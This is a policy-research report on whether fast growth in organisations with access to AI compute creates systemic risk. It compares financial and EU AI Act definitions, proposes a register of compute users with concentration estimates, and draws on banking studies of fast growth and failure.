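# Systemic risks from rapid expansion of compute access to many new developers

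## What compute access is and when a risk is systemic

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. An organisation has access to compute when it can use such chips, or a model that runs on somebody else's. The number of organisations with access grows every year, which raises the question, familiar to bank supervisors, of whether a rapid influx of newcomers can create systemic risk. A risk is systemic when it spreads across many organisations or to society at large. The concepts for answering this question come from both AI policy and finance, which sometimes use the same words differently.

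*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. AI companies need compute both to develop models and to deploy them. During development, a model learns from large quantities of data, and this training uses more compute than any other part of development. During deployment, the model answers questions or writes code for users, often in many copies at once, and each response requires further computation. A developer, meaning any organisation that trains, adapts or builds products on AI models, may need compute for one or both phases, and this largely determines the kind of access it seeks.

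### Routes to AI capability

Developers who own their chips are the most independent. They can train a model from scratch, adapt an existing one or run one, and can switch between these without anyone's consent. Few can afford to own chips at the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the largest AI data centre it knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of about $35 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, and SpaceX has since acquired it.

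Most developers rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A developer that rents can technically do everything an owner can, including training models, but the cloud company can refuse or end the contract. Compute can also be rented through a chain of companies. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller specialist clouds and rents it out to its own customers, while SpaceX builds its own data centres and rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. One company can therefore be a competitor, supplier and customer of another, and a list of who owns chips gives only a rough idea of who uses them.

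A third group of developers buys API access rather than using chips directly. They pay to use a model through a programming interface, while the model stays on its owner's servers. The customer sends a request, receives the model's output and can build a product around it. Some model owners also let customers adapt a model, but the adapted copy normally stays on the provider's servers, and the customer cannot inspect the model's inner workings or move it elsewhere. This is the cheapest form of access, but it leaves the developer most dependent on its supplier, who can alter or withdraw the model. The large clouds both rent out chips and sell API access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so one provider may serve both kinds of customer.

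Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model without the developer's permission. The user still needs compute, but far less than the developer used to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8×10^25 arithmetic operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, which it then released, and a firm that downloads the model pays only to run or adapt it. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips, which a supplier can withhold because they are physical objects, with trained models, which are files that anyone can copy. A cloud company can still refuse to rent chips to a customer who wants to use an open-weight model, but it can do little about one who already has enough hardware, and the developer cannot recall the files.

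### Units of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it took. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which is a five followed by 26 zeros.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Companies own chips from several makers, so Epoch AI converts each type by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs roughly 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

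Total processing performance, or TPP, rates a single type of chip, and American officials use it to decide which chips companies may export. It is the chip's processing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length adjusts for this. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,840, according to the news report *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a threshold of 21,000. American officials now review exports to China case by case, rather than refusing them by default, if the chips are below this threshold and also meet a limit on memory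 speed.

The H100 has the same processing performance as the H200, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). Dividing that performance figure, 15,840, by the bit length, 16, gives about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take one H100 about 16,000 years and 100,000 H100s about two months. Real runs take longer because chips don't stay at peak speed throughout. Renting is important because few developers need 100,000 chips all year, and even fewer could buy them.

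### Systemic risk in finance

Most G20 governments had no formal definition of systemic importance when they asked for guidance after the financial crisis that began in 2007. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, where firms produce and households spend.

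Both conditions exclude many events. A stock market crash that makes millions of people poorer may not count as systemic, because banks can keep lending and processing payments while shares lose value. The same crash does count if it weakens banks so much that they cut lending to firms. A sharp rise in the cost of a service is also a disruption, even if the service remains available.

The staff proposed judging an institution's importance by its size, whether others could provide the same service if it failed, and how much its distress would make distress at others more likely. They added that individually small institutions can matter collectively if they get into trouble at the same time, which is relevant to a large group of small new developers. They also warned against drawing a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions, because in a weak economy losses are more likely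 to coincide and the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can set off a general loss of confidence.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act and the accompanying definition, systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the businesses that build on a model to their customers.

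The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard moves and is awkward to apply, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

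Training compute is a convenient test because it is a number, though outsiders often have to estimate it. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 2.1×10^25. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. Where developers disclosed too little, its analysts inferred compute from test scores. When they tried this method on models with known figures, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A fixed threshold will also cover more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

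A more basic difficulty is that dangerous capability does not always take much compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. AlphaFold 2 is not itself a threat, but a harmful model trained with similar compute for an equally narrow purpose would fall outside the Act's definition, because it would use too little compute to trigger the presumption and be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

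The systemic-risk threshold is also of little use for judging firms that adapt models. The Commission's guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly, and the rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is nearly 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold itself. A newcomer that rents a few dozen chips to adapt the model for its own customers will use far less compute than that.

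### Where the definitions part

If a software fault at a large cloud company stopped payments at dozens of banks for a week and employers could not pay wages, financial authorities would call the event systemic. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, warned of this kind of dependence on a few technology suppliers. Yet the event would fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, because the fault is unrelated to what any advanced model can do.

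Suppose criminals use one of the most capable general-purpose models to shut down hospitals in several countries, while banks keep working normally. The risk is systemic in the EU's sense because the harm to public health and safety stems from the model's capabilities. It is not systemic in the financial sense, however many patients are harmed, because no financial service has failed.

The two definitions can also overlap. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point out in *AI and systemic risk* that widespread use of similar AI models can leave financial firms with similar exposures and amplify market reactions. If one very advanced model led many banks to sell the same assets at the same time, and this caused lending to largely stop, both definitions could apply.

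The case most relevant to growth in the number of developers may meet neither the financial definition nor the AI Act's. For example, 2,000 small companies might build medical advice services on the same modest open-weight model, and a flaw in the model might make all of them give the same bad advice about a common drug. The failures would coincide and harm many people, even though no bank was in trouble and the model was far below 10^25 FLOP. A definition that covers this case is that systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide so widely that they harm a whole system and people outside it. It takes the concern with spread and coincidence from finance, and the concern with harm outside finance from the AI Act. This wider definition is vague because it has no numerical threshold like 10^25 FLOP, so a supervisor would have to judge how widely failures must spread or coincide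 to qualify.

### One bank at a time, or all of them together

The 2008 financial crisis taught supervisors to look for risks that many banks share. In the years before it, banks in the United States and Europe bought large quantities of securities whose value depended on American home loans. An official who examined any one of these banks usually saw a firm that met its capital requirements and held highly rated assets, but no one was responsible for noticing that the banks held the same assets. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost value at all the banks at once. Banks that sold them to raise cash drove the price down further and weakened the others. Banks then grew wary of lending to one another, and credit to firms and households shrank.

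Microprudential supervision, which Hernández de Cos describes as the view from the bottom up, checks the soundness of each institution. Macroprudential supervision is the view from the top down, and it addresses risk that builds up across all institutions together. An official who studies one bank at a time can miss this shared risk, because each bank's own chance of failing can be the same whether or not the banks would fail together. For example, if ten banks each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they hold identical assets and always fail together, that chance is 5%.

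In the macroprudential view, a risk can be systemic even without a very large firm at its centre. Looking back on the bank failures of 2023, Hernández de Cos observed that contagion can come more from similar business or funding models than from the size of the bank that fails. Supervisors still need to oversee individual firms. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, argue that supervisors should calibrate their tools for the whole system but apply them to each institution, which requires measuring how much each contributes to the total risk. For AI developers, a microprudential supervisor would ask whether a given company tests its models properly, while a macroprudential supervisor would ask how many companies rely on the same model or the same cloud.

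People compare compute with credit because both are scarce and supplied by a few intermediaries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all of them except Meta run clouds that rent it to outsiders. Like a bank with a loan applicant, a cloud company deals with its customer before the customer has the means to do damage, which makes it a natural place for a regulatory check.

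## Counting who has access and how fast the number grows

Each cloud company and model provider knows its own customers, but nobody publishes a list of all the organisations with access to compute, so a supervisor would have to compile one. A partial precedent is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that the G20 governments backed after the 2008 financial crisis. It identifies each firm active in financial markets and links it to its parent company. The same code would work for most firms that rent chips, but not for an individual programmer who buys API access with a credit card. It also doesn't show how much compute a firm has.

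### Designing the register

Companies under common control should normally count as one organisation. Otherwise a bank that opened accounts for thirty subsidiaries would count as thirty new organisations. AI labs inside large technology companies are harder to classify. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with Google's advertising business and cloud customers, including its competitor Anthropic. The register therefore needs an entry for the parent company, with a line beneath it for each unit that decides how to use its own compute.

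Control is also hard to assign when one company runs another's model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own servers, and OpenAI may be unable to redirect those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company sells its models. This choice may change the totals by 10–25%. A supervisor could avoid having to make it by recording who owns each block of compute, which company controls its use and which customer it serves.

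Anthropic's customer base suggests where to set a size threshold for reporting. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they provided 74% of revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Anthropic could list the larger customers by name and report the others as a single total. The same threshold would also work for customers who rent chips, since $100,000 pays for about six H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Small customers can do harm too, so falling below the threshold should not exempt anyone from other checks.

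A threshold set in dollars represents a different amount of compute when prices change. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the budget version of its GPT-5.6 model, by 80%, according to the Bulgarian news report *За по-малко от 4 години* (2026). A customer with a $100,000 bill could then buy the same work for $20,000 and drop off the register. Physical units are steadier, so the supervisor could count chip-hours in H100-equivalents for renters and tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for API customers.

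Each entry also needs the route of access and the date access began. Many organisations will appear under several routes, for example because they rent chips for one product and buy API access for another. The chips that serve API requests already appear under the model provider, so a supervisor who adds up compute across all routes will count them twice. The start date distinguishes new organisations from old ones that have grown.

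### Customers of the large model providers

More than 1,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $1 million over 12 months and about 250 spent at least $10 million, according to the company's share-sale prospectus (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). The number spending more than $100,000 rose more than twelvefold from about 950 a year earlier. Most of that rise came in 2026, since Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the increase from the end of 2025 at eightfold.

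Much of this growth probably came from existing customers. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. A firm that spent $12,000 then and grew at the average pace would now spend $108,000 and count as a new large customer, although it had access all along.

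Payment records also show spending rising much faster than the number of organisations with access, at least among customers of Ramp, a company that processes business payments. Ramp tracks which AI services a sample of 85,000 customers pay for. Understanding AI reports that the share paying Anthropic has reached 45% but has barely grown since July 2026, and that OpenAI's share has been flat since mid-2025. Ramp's customers may not be typical of all firms.

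OpenAI's figures are harder to use because they count different things. In the summer of 2026 the company announced that it had more than a billion active users and more than two million business customers, according to The Yeshiva World's *OpenAI Says Its Products Now Reach More Than 1 Billion Active Users*. These totals cover the chatbot ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API, so many of those businesses may build nothing of their own. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives more than 9 million paying business users, but these are people rather than organisations, and one employer may account for thousands. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* reported in early 2026 that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, the API business alone had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in a single month. A supervisor would need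 the number of separate organisations with API accounts, which none of these figures provides.

### New labs and large renters

Counts of new AI labs come largely from investors and commentators, so a supervisor should treat them as leads to follow up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry commentary, reports that hundreds of AI startups have raised $100 million or more, but only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs. The largest sums go to very few companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Understanding AI.

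Even so, a newcomer can rent a great deal of compute. SpaceX has agreed to rent out parts of its Colossus data centres near Memphis to three companies. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 in May 2026, and has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, and Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, $150 million a month. If Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google, it gets about 18,000 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1-405B, a model well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

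There are probably few enough renters on this scale for a supervisor to list them all by name. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, earned 45% of its revenue from one customer in the first quarter of 2026 and 20% from another, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the first is Microsoft and the second is OpenAI. But Microsoft sublets some of its capacity, so CoreWeave may not know who ends up using the chips that bring in nearly half its revenue.

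Users of public compute programmes should be easier to count. Programmes such as the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the EU's AI Factories offer researchers and small firms time on publicly supported machines. Applicants have to say who they are and what they want to do, which is much of what the register would require. A supervisor should still count these users separately, because a three-month research grant is a different kind of access from a multi-year commercial contract.

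### How much compute the leading labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates how much of the world's compute goes to the largest developers. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operational at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

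The five best-resourced labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs) probably used less than half of the total compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Other users likely include smaller developers, firms running open-weight models, and companies that use AI for images, biology, robotics or content recommendation.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. That much power could run about 1.3 million Nvidia H100 chips, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay in installation, and arrived at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A separate calculation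 from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million.

Evidence on the other labs is mostly weaker. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo to investors from its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's figure by multiplying the number of Google's working chips by the share it thought DeepMind used, which could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds.

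In September 2026 Epoch AI published new estimates for the end of 2025, with ranges that it thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
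| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 18%. Both results fit the May estimate. If only 12 million were operational, the five labs' share would be about 51%, but slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs. The figures cover only American developers so far (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026), so they exclude China's leading labs.

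OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Newer figures suggest that the leaders are still pulling ahead. World compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, with the end date given by the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending is only a loose guide to capacity, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar, but by May 2026 rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

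### More developers, more concentrated compute

Epoch AI illustrates where such a gap in growth rates could lead. Suppose two companies hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling to about 40% in two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and doesn't think two years of data establish a stable trend. Long-term contracts already tie up much of the remaining compute, and once the leaders hold most of the supply, they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips.

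By the same arithmetic, everyone else's compute would still grow nearly fiftyfold over the five years. Smaller developers could each become far more capable even as their combined share fell from 80% to about 16%. For a supervisor worried about what newcomers can do, the amount of compute they have is therefore a better guide than their share of the total.

A count of developers can mislead because it doesn't measure how concentrated the market is. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every participant's percentage share. Ten developers with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000. If there are instead forty developers, with two holding 40% each and the other 38 splitting the remaining 20% equally, the two large ones contribute 2 × 40², or 3,200, and the small ones add only about 10, for a total of about 3,210. The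 second market has four times as many developers, but it is as concentrated as a market with about three equal developers.

Compute use is still far from that point. The five labs' estimated shares contribute about 325 to the index, and the rest of the world adds little if its compute is spread over many users. If OpenAI and Anthropic each held 40% of compute, roughly their shares after five years in Epoch AI's illustration, those two labs alone would contribute 3,200.

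Ownership is already more concentrated than use. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute and Meta about a tenth, so even if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the rest of the 71% evenly, the concentration index for owners is at least 1,150. This helps a supervisor, because a handful of owners could supply much of the register.

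Only part of a model provider's compute is spread among the thousands of customers who use it through the API, and the rest remains concentrated in the company. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so a larger share of it was spread among users.

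### What corrupts the count

Resellers can make the count too high or too low. Financial Express reports that sales through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. In 2025 these sales went through Amazon and Google, which collect the customers' payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A firm that buys from both Anthropic and Amazon may be counted twice. A software company that builds Claude, Anthropic's model, into a product for 5,000 clinics is counted once, although all the clinics depend on the model.

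Subsidiaries inflate the count when each opens its own account, and they can also hide a large user. If the threshold is $100,000, a group that spends $90,000 through each of ten subsidiaries stays off the register while buying $900,000 of access. Grouping accounts by parent company solves this only if the owners identify themselves honestly. Anthropic has found networks of fraudulent accounts, which can make one organisation look like thousands of customers.

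Open-weight models leave the largest gap in the count, because a developer that runs one on its own chips appears in no provider's records. *За по-малко от 4 години* reports that many companies are saving money by switching from the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models to simpler ones, including open models from China. A company that switches to an open model may disappear from the API count just as it gains more freedom. Download totals are a poor substitute, because one firm may download a model a hundred times while another downloads it once and copies it to a thousand machines.

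A supervisor can at least estimate how much compute the register misses by comparing its total with the number of chips in operation. By Epoch AI's figures, the five labs account for all but about 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use perhaps 1.5 million of these for other internal purposes, such as recommending content and adverts. The remaining chips amount to more than 8 million H100-equivalents, about half the world's compute, and Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of who uses them. Cloud companies could identify the users who rent chips, but probably not developers who run their own smuggled chips. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its estimate of the compute that Chinese companies own.

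## Deciding whether fast growth is a warning sign: evidence from banking

With a register of who has access to compute, a supervisor could see how fast each access provider (a company that rents out chips or sells API access) is adding customers. Fast growth might mean that providers have lowered their standards to win business, or simply that more people want a useful product. Bank supervisors face the same question when lending grows, and they have long records of which fast-growing banks later got into trouble. Providers can be compared to banks and developers to borrowers, but only loosely, because the banking studies measure how much money a bank lends rather than how many borrowers it has.

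### What happens before a bank fails

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) draws on the accounts of 37,361 American banks, 5,120 of which failed. The data cover 1863 to 1941 and 1959 to 2024, and the earlier period includes only banks with a federal charter.

The three economists first traced each failing bank's accounts over its last ten years. On average, assets grew by 34% after inflation between the tenth and the third year before failure, mostly through lending, then shrank in the last two years. The growth works out to only about 4% a year, although it was considerably larger among banks that failed after 1959. Because the figure measures failing banks against their own past, it doesn't show whether they grew faster than banks that survived.

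The economists sorted all banks into five groups by their growth over the previous three years and checked how many in each group later failed. In the short term, the slowest growers failed most often, probably because a shrinking bank is already in trouble. Over three to five years, the fastest growers and the banks that had shrunk most were most likely to fail. Fast growth is therefore an early warning sign, and the growth may have stopped by the time a bank is close to failing.

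They also built a statistical model that scores each bank's risk from its profitability, funding, growth and age, and from the state of the economy. Given one bank that fails within a year and one that doesn't, the model ranks the failing bank as riskier 86% of the time in the data up to 1934 and 95% of the time in the data since 1959. Guessing would get 50%. But growth added little to the model's accuracy. In the modern data, a measure of profitability reached 95% without growth, and adding growth and economic conditions made no real difference.

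Even a model this good raises many false alarms, because failures are rare. A supervisor who accepts wrongly flagging 10% of sound banks can catch 92% of modern failures a year ahead. About 34 in every 10,000 banks fail in an average year, so out of 10,000 banks the supervisor would correctly flag about 31 and wrongly flag nearly 1,000.

Looking only at famous failures makes rapid growth seem a better predictor of bank failure than it is, because it leaves out the banks that grew just as fast and came to no harm. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reports that the failures of Continental Illinois in 1984 and Washington Mutual in 2008 both followed rapid lending growth, and that each was the largest American bank failure up to that time.

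### Runs and unstable funding

In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money. In theory, this can destroy a sound bank by leaving it no time to sell its loans at a fair price, but Correia and colleagues conclude that runs seldom destroyed sound banks. Before the United States introduced federal deposit insurance in the 1930s, failing banks lost an average of 14% of their deposits shortly before they closed. Yet the banks that suffered runs had been about as weak beforehand as other failing banks, and the model predicted both groups' failures about equally well.

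Officials who wound up failed banks recovered, on average, only 75% of what the banks owed, which suggests that most were already insolvent. About 8% of failures involved a run on a solvent bank if the closure itself destroyed none of the bank's value, and 22% did if it destroyed 20%. Prior insolvency explains failures during the Great Depression less well, because more banks failed than their financial accounts predicted. Correia, Luck and Verner found in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) that stronger banks usually survived runs by borrowing from other banks, demonstrating their strength or temporarily suspending withdrawals.

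The study gives more support to a slower funding problem, in which failing banks relied increasingly on noncore funding, money from sources other than ordinary depositors, such as short-term loans from other institutions. This funding costs more than ordinary deposits, and lenders can withdraw it quickly. In the modern data, banks in the worst 5% for both profitability and noncore funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with 1% for all banks. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a bank may borrow this way to pay for a reckless expansion or because it is already losing money.

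This mechanism would apply to compute only if compute providers bought chips with debt they had to repay whether or not they found customers. A provider with idle chips and a loan payment due next month has a reason to accept a customer it would otherwise refuse. Bank runs are a weaker parallel, because customers who leave a compute provider don't take its chips with them.

### Looser standards and neglected risk

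In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016) studied 664 publicly traded American banks with at least $2 billion in assets, ranking them each year by loan growth over the previous three years. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks returned about 7.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest-growing quarter. The fast growers were also about five percentage points more likely to have a share price crash, defined as a return among the worst 5% in the sample. Growth over a single year was a much weaker predictor.

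The banks' accounts suggest that many managers didn't expect the losses that followed fast growth. Banks should set money aside for the loan losses they expect. At the end of their growth spurt, the fast growers reported higher profits than the slow growers and set aside less for losses. The difference was 0.38% of loans, which is large given that the average bank set aside 0.68%. Three years later, the fast growers were less profitable than the slow growers and were setting aside more, by 0.17% of loans. Stock analysts had also forecast higher earnings for the fast growers than those banks went on to achieve.

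Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested several other explanations. The pattern remained when they left out recession years, so bad luck with the economy can't account for it. It also held for banks that grew without buying other banks, but not for growth in assets other than loans. The most likely explanation is that the banks grew by making riskier loans and charging too little for the risk. The study can't establish why. Managers may have been too optimistic, or they may have rewarded staff for loan volume and missed the risks they took. Some may have known about the risks and hidden them.

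Looser standards would be a problem at access providers if they won customers by dropping checks that would have stopped harmful customers. A cloud company that cuts approval time from a week to ten minutes has lowered its standards only if the longer review used to catch something. Neglected risk would be a problem, as in banking, if misuse took months to come to light, because a provider would see the revenue from new customers long before the harm and could mistake the delay for a good safety record.

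### New lenders and the customers they attract

New banks are the closest parallel to new cloud companies. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016), a study for the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, followed 1,042 small banks that opened between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 12.8% of them had failed, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. The typical new bank's assets grew by 169% to 246% in its first year, depending on the year it opened.

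New banks look healthy at first because their loans haven't had time to go bad and they still have much of their founders' money. *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*, an earlier FDIC study (Yom, 2005), found that new banks' condition mostly began to worsen after the third year, which is also when supervisors stopped watching them so closely. Weaker supervision may have contributed, but loans would have started to go bad at about that age anyway.

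At the end of 2004, banks up to eight years old were growing at a median of 22% a year, compared with 5% for small established banks, and the share of their assets in risky construction loans was more than twice as high. Yom suggests that a new bank must grow quickly to cover the cost of its staff and premises, and that commercial property loans are tempting because they bring large upfront fees. A new bank may also suffer from adverse selection, because good borrowers already have a bank and so a newcomer receives more applications from people other banks have turned down.

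New banks held more construction loans than established ones partly because new banks tend to open where property is booming. When Yom compared new and established banks within the same state, the new ones in New Jersey and Florida still held more of these loans, but in Georgia the difference was too small to be conclusive.

The evidence that inexperience itself causes failure is weak. After the oil price fell in 1986, 39% of new Texas banks failed within four years, compared with 21% of established ones. But research that Yom cites found that new banks didn't fail significantly more often than established banks with similar capital and risks. The customers and risks that new banks took on seem to have mattered more than their age.

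New cloud companies would face adverse selection if developers that the large clouds had refused for safety reasons went to a smaller cloud that didn't know about the refusal. But a developer refused because it couldn't pay may be harmless. Inexperience would matter if new providers' staff could judge a customer's credit but not the purpose of a large training run.

Most new banks did not fail, however, and those that did caused limited damage. Lee and Yom put the cost of these failures at $8.9 billion, or 14.3% of the cost of all American bank failures from 2008 to 2015. The failure of one large lender, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion. The new banks that survived had grown faster on average than those that failed, perhaps because banks shrink as they get into trouble. The banks that failed differed from the survivors in their weak finances and heavy construction lending.

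### Credit booms in whole countries

Lending can also surge across a whole country, which is closer to every access provider growing at once. *Policies for Macrofinancial Stability* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and colleagues, 2012) describes how such a boom can lead to looser lending standards, excessive borrowing and inflated asset prices. *Credit booms and macrofinancial stability* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and colleagues, 2016) reports that only one credit boom in three led to a financial crisis, and that those booms tended to be larger and last longer.

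A supervisor who treated every boom as the start of a crisis would therefore be wrong two times out of three. More refined models do better, but they still predict national crises less accurately than individual bank failures. Given one period that leads to a crisis and one that doesn't, models based on credit and asset prices typically rank the first as riskier 65–75% of the time, according to Correia and colleagues. Still, a one-in-three chance of a financial crisis is high enough to justify some precautions, and supervisors track how far credit has outgrown the economy.

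Credit booms are more likely to end in crisis when they set off rapid growth in construction, according to Central Banking's *Credit-fuelled construction booms lead to busts*, a report on research covering 1970 to 2014. The equivalent for compute would be a boom concentrated in an especially dangerous use, such as designing biological agents. An equally large rise in customer-service chatbots would be less worrying. Looser standards would spread across the whole market only if providers also competed for the same customers, so that careful providers lost business to those that checked less.

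### Who bears the loss

The banks studied by Fahlenbrach and colleagues made these mistakes even though they kept the loans on their books and lost money when borrowers defaulted. An access provider may have less reason than these banks to be careful.

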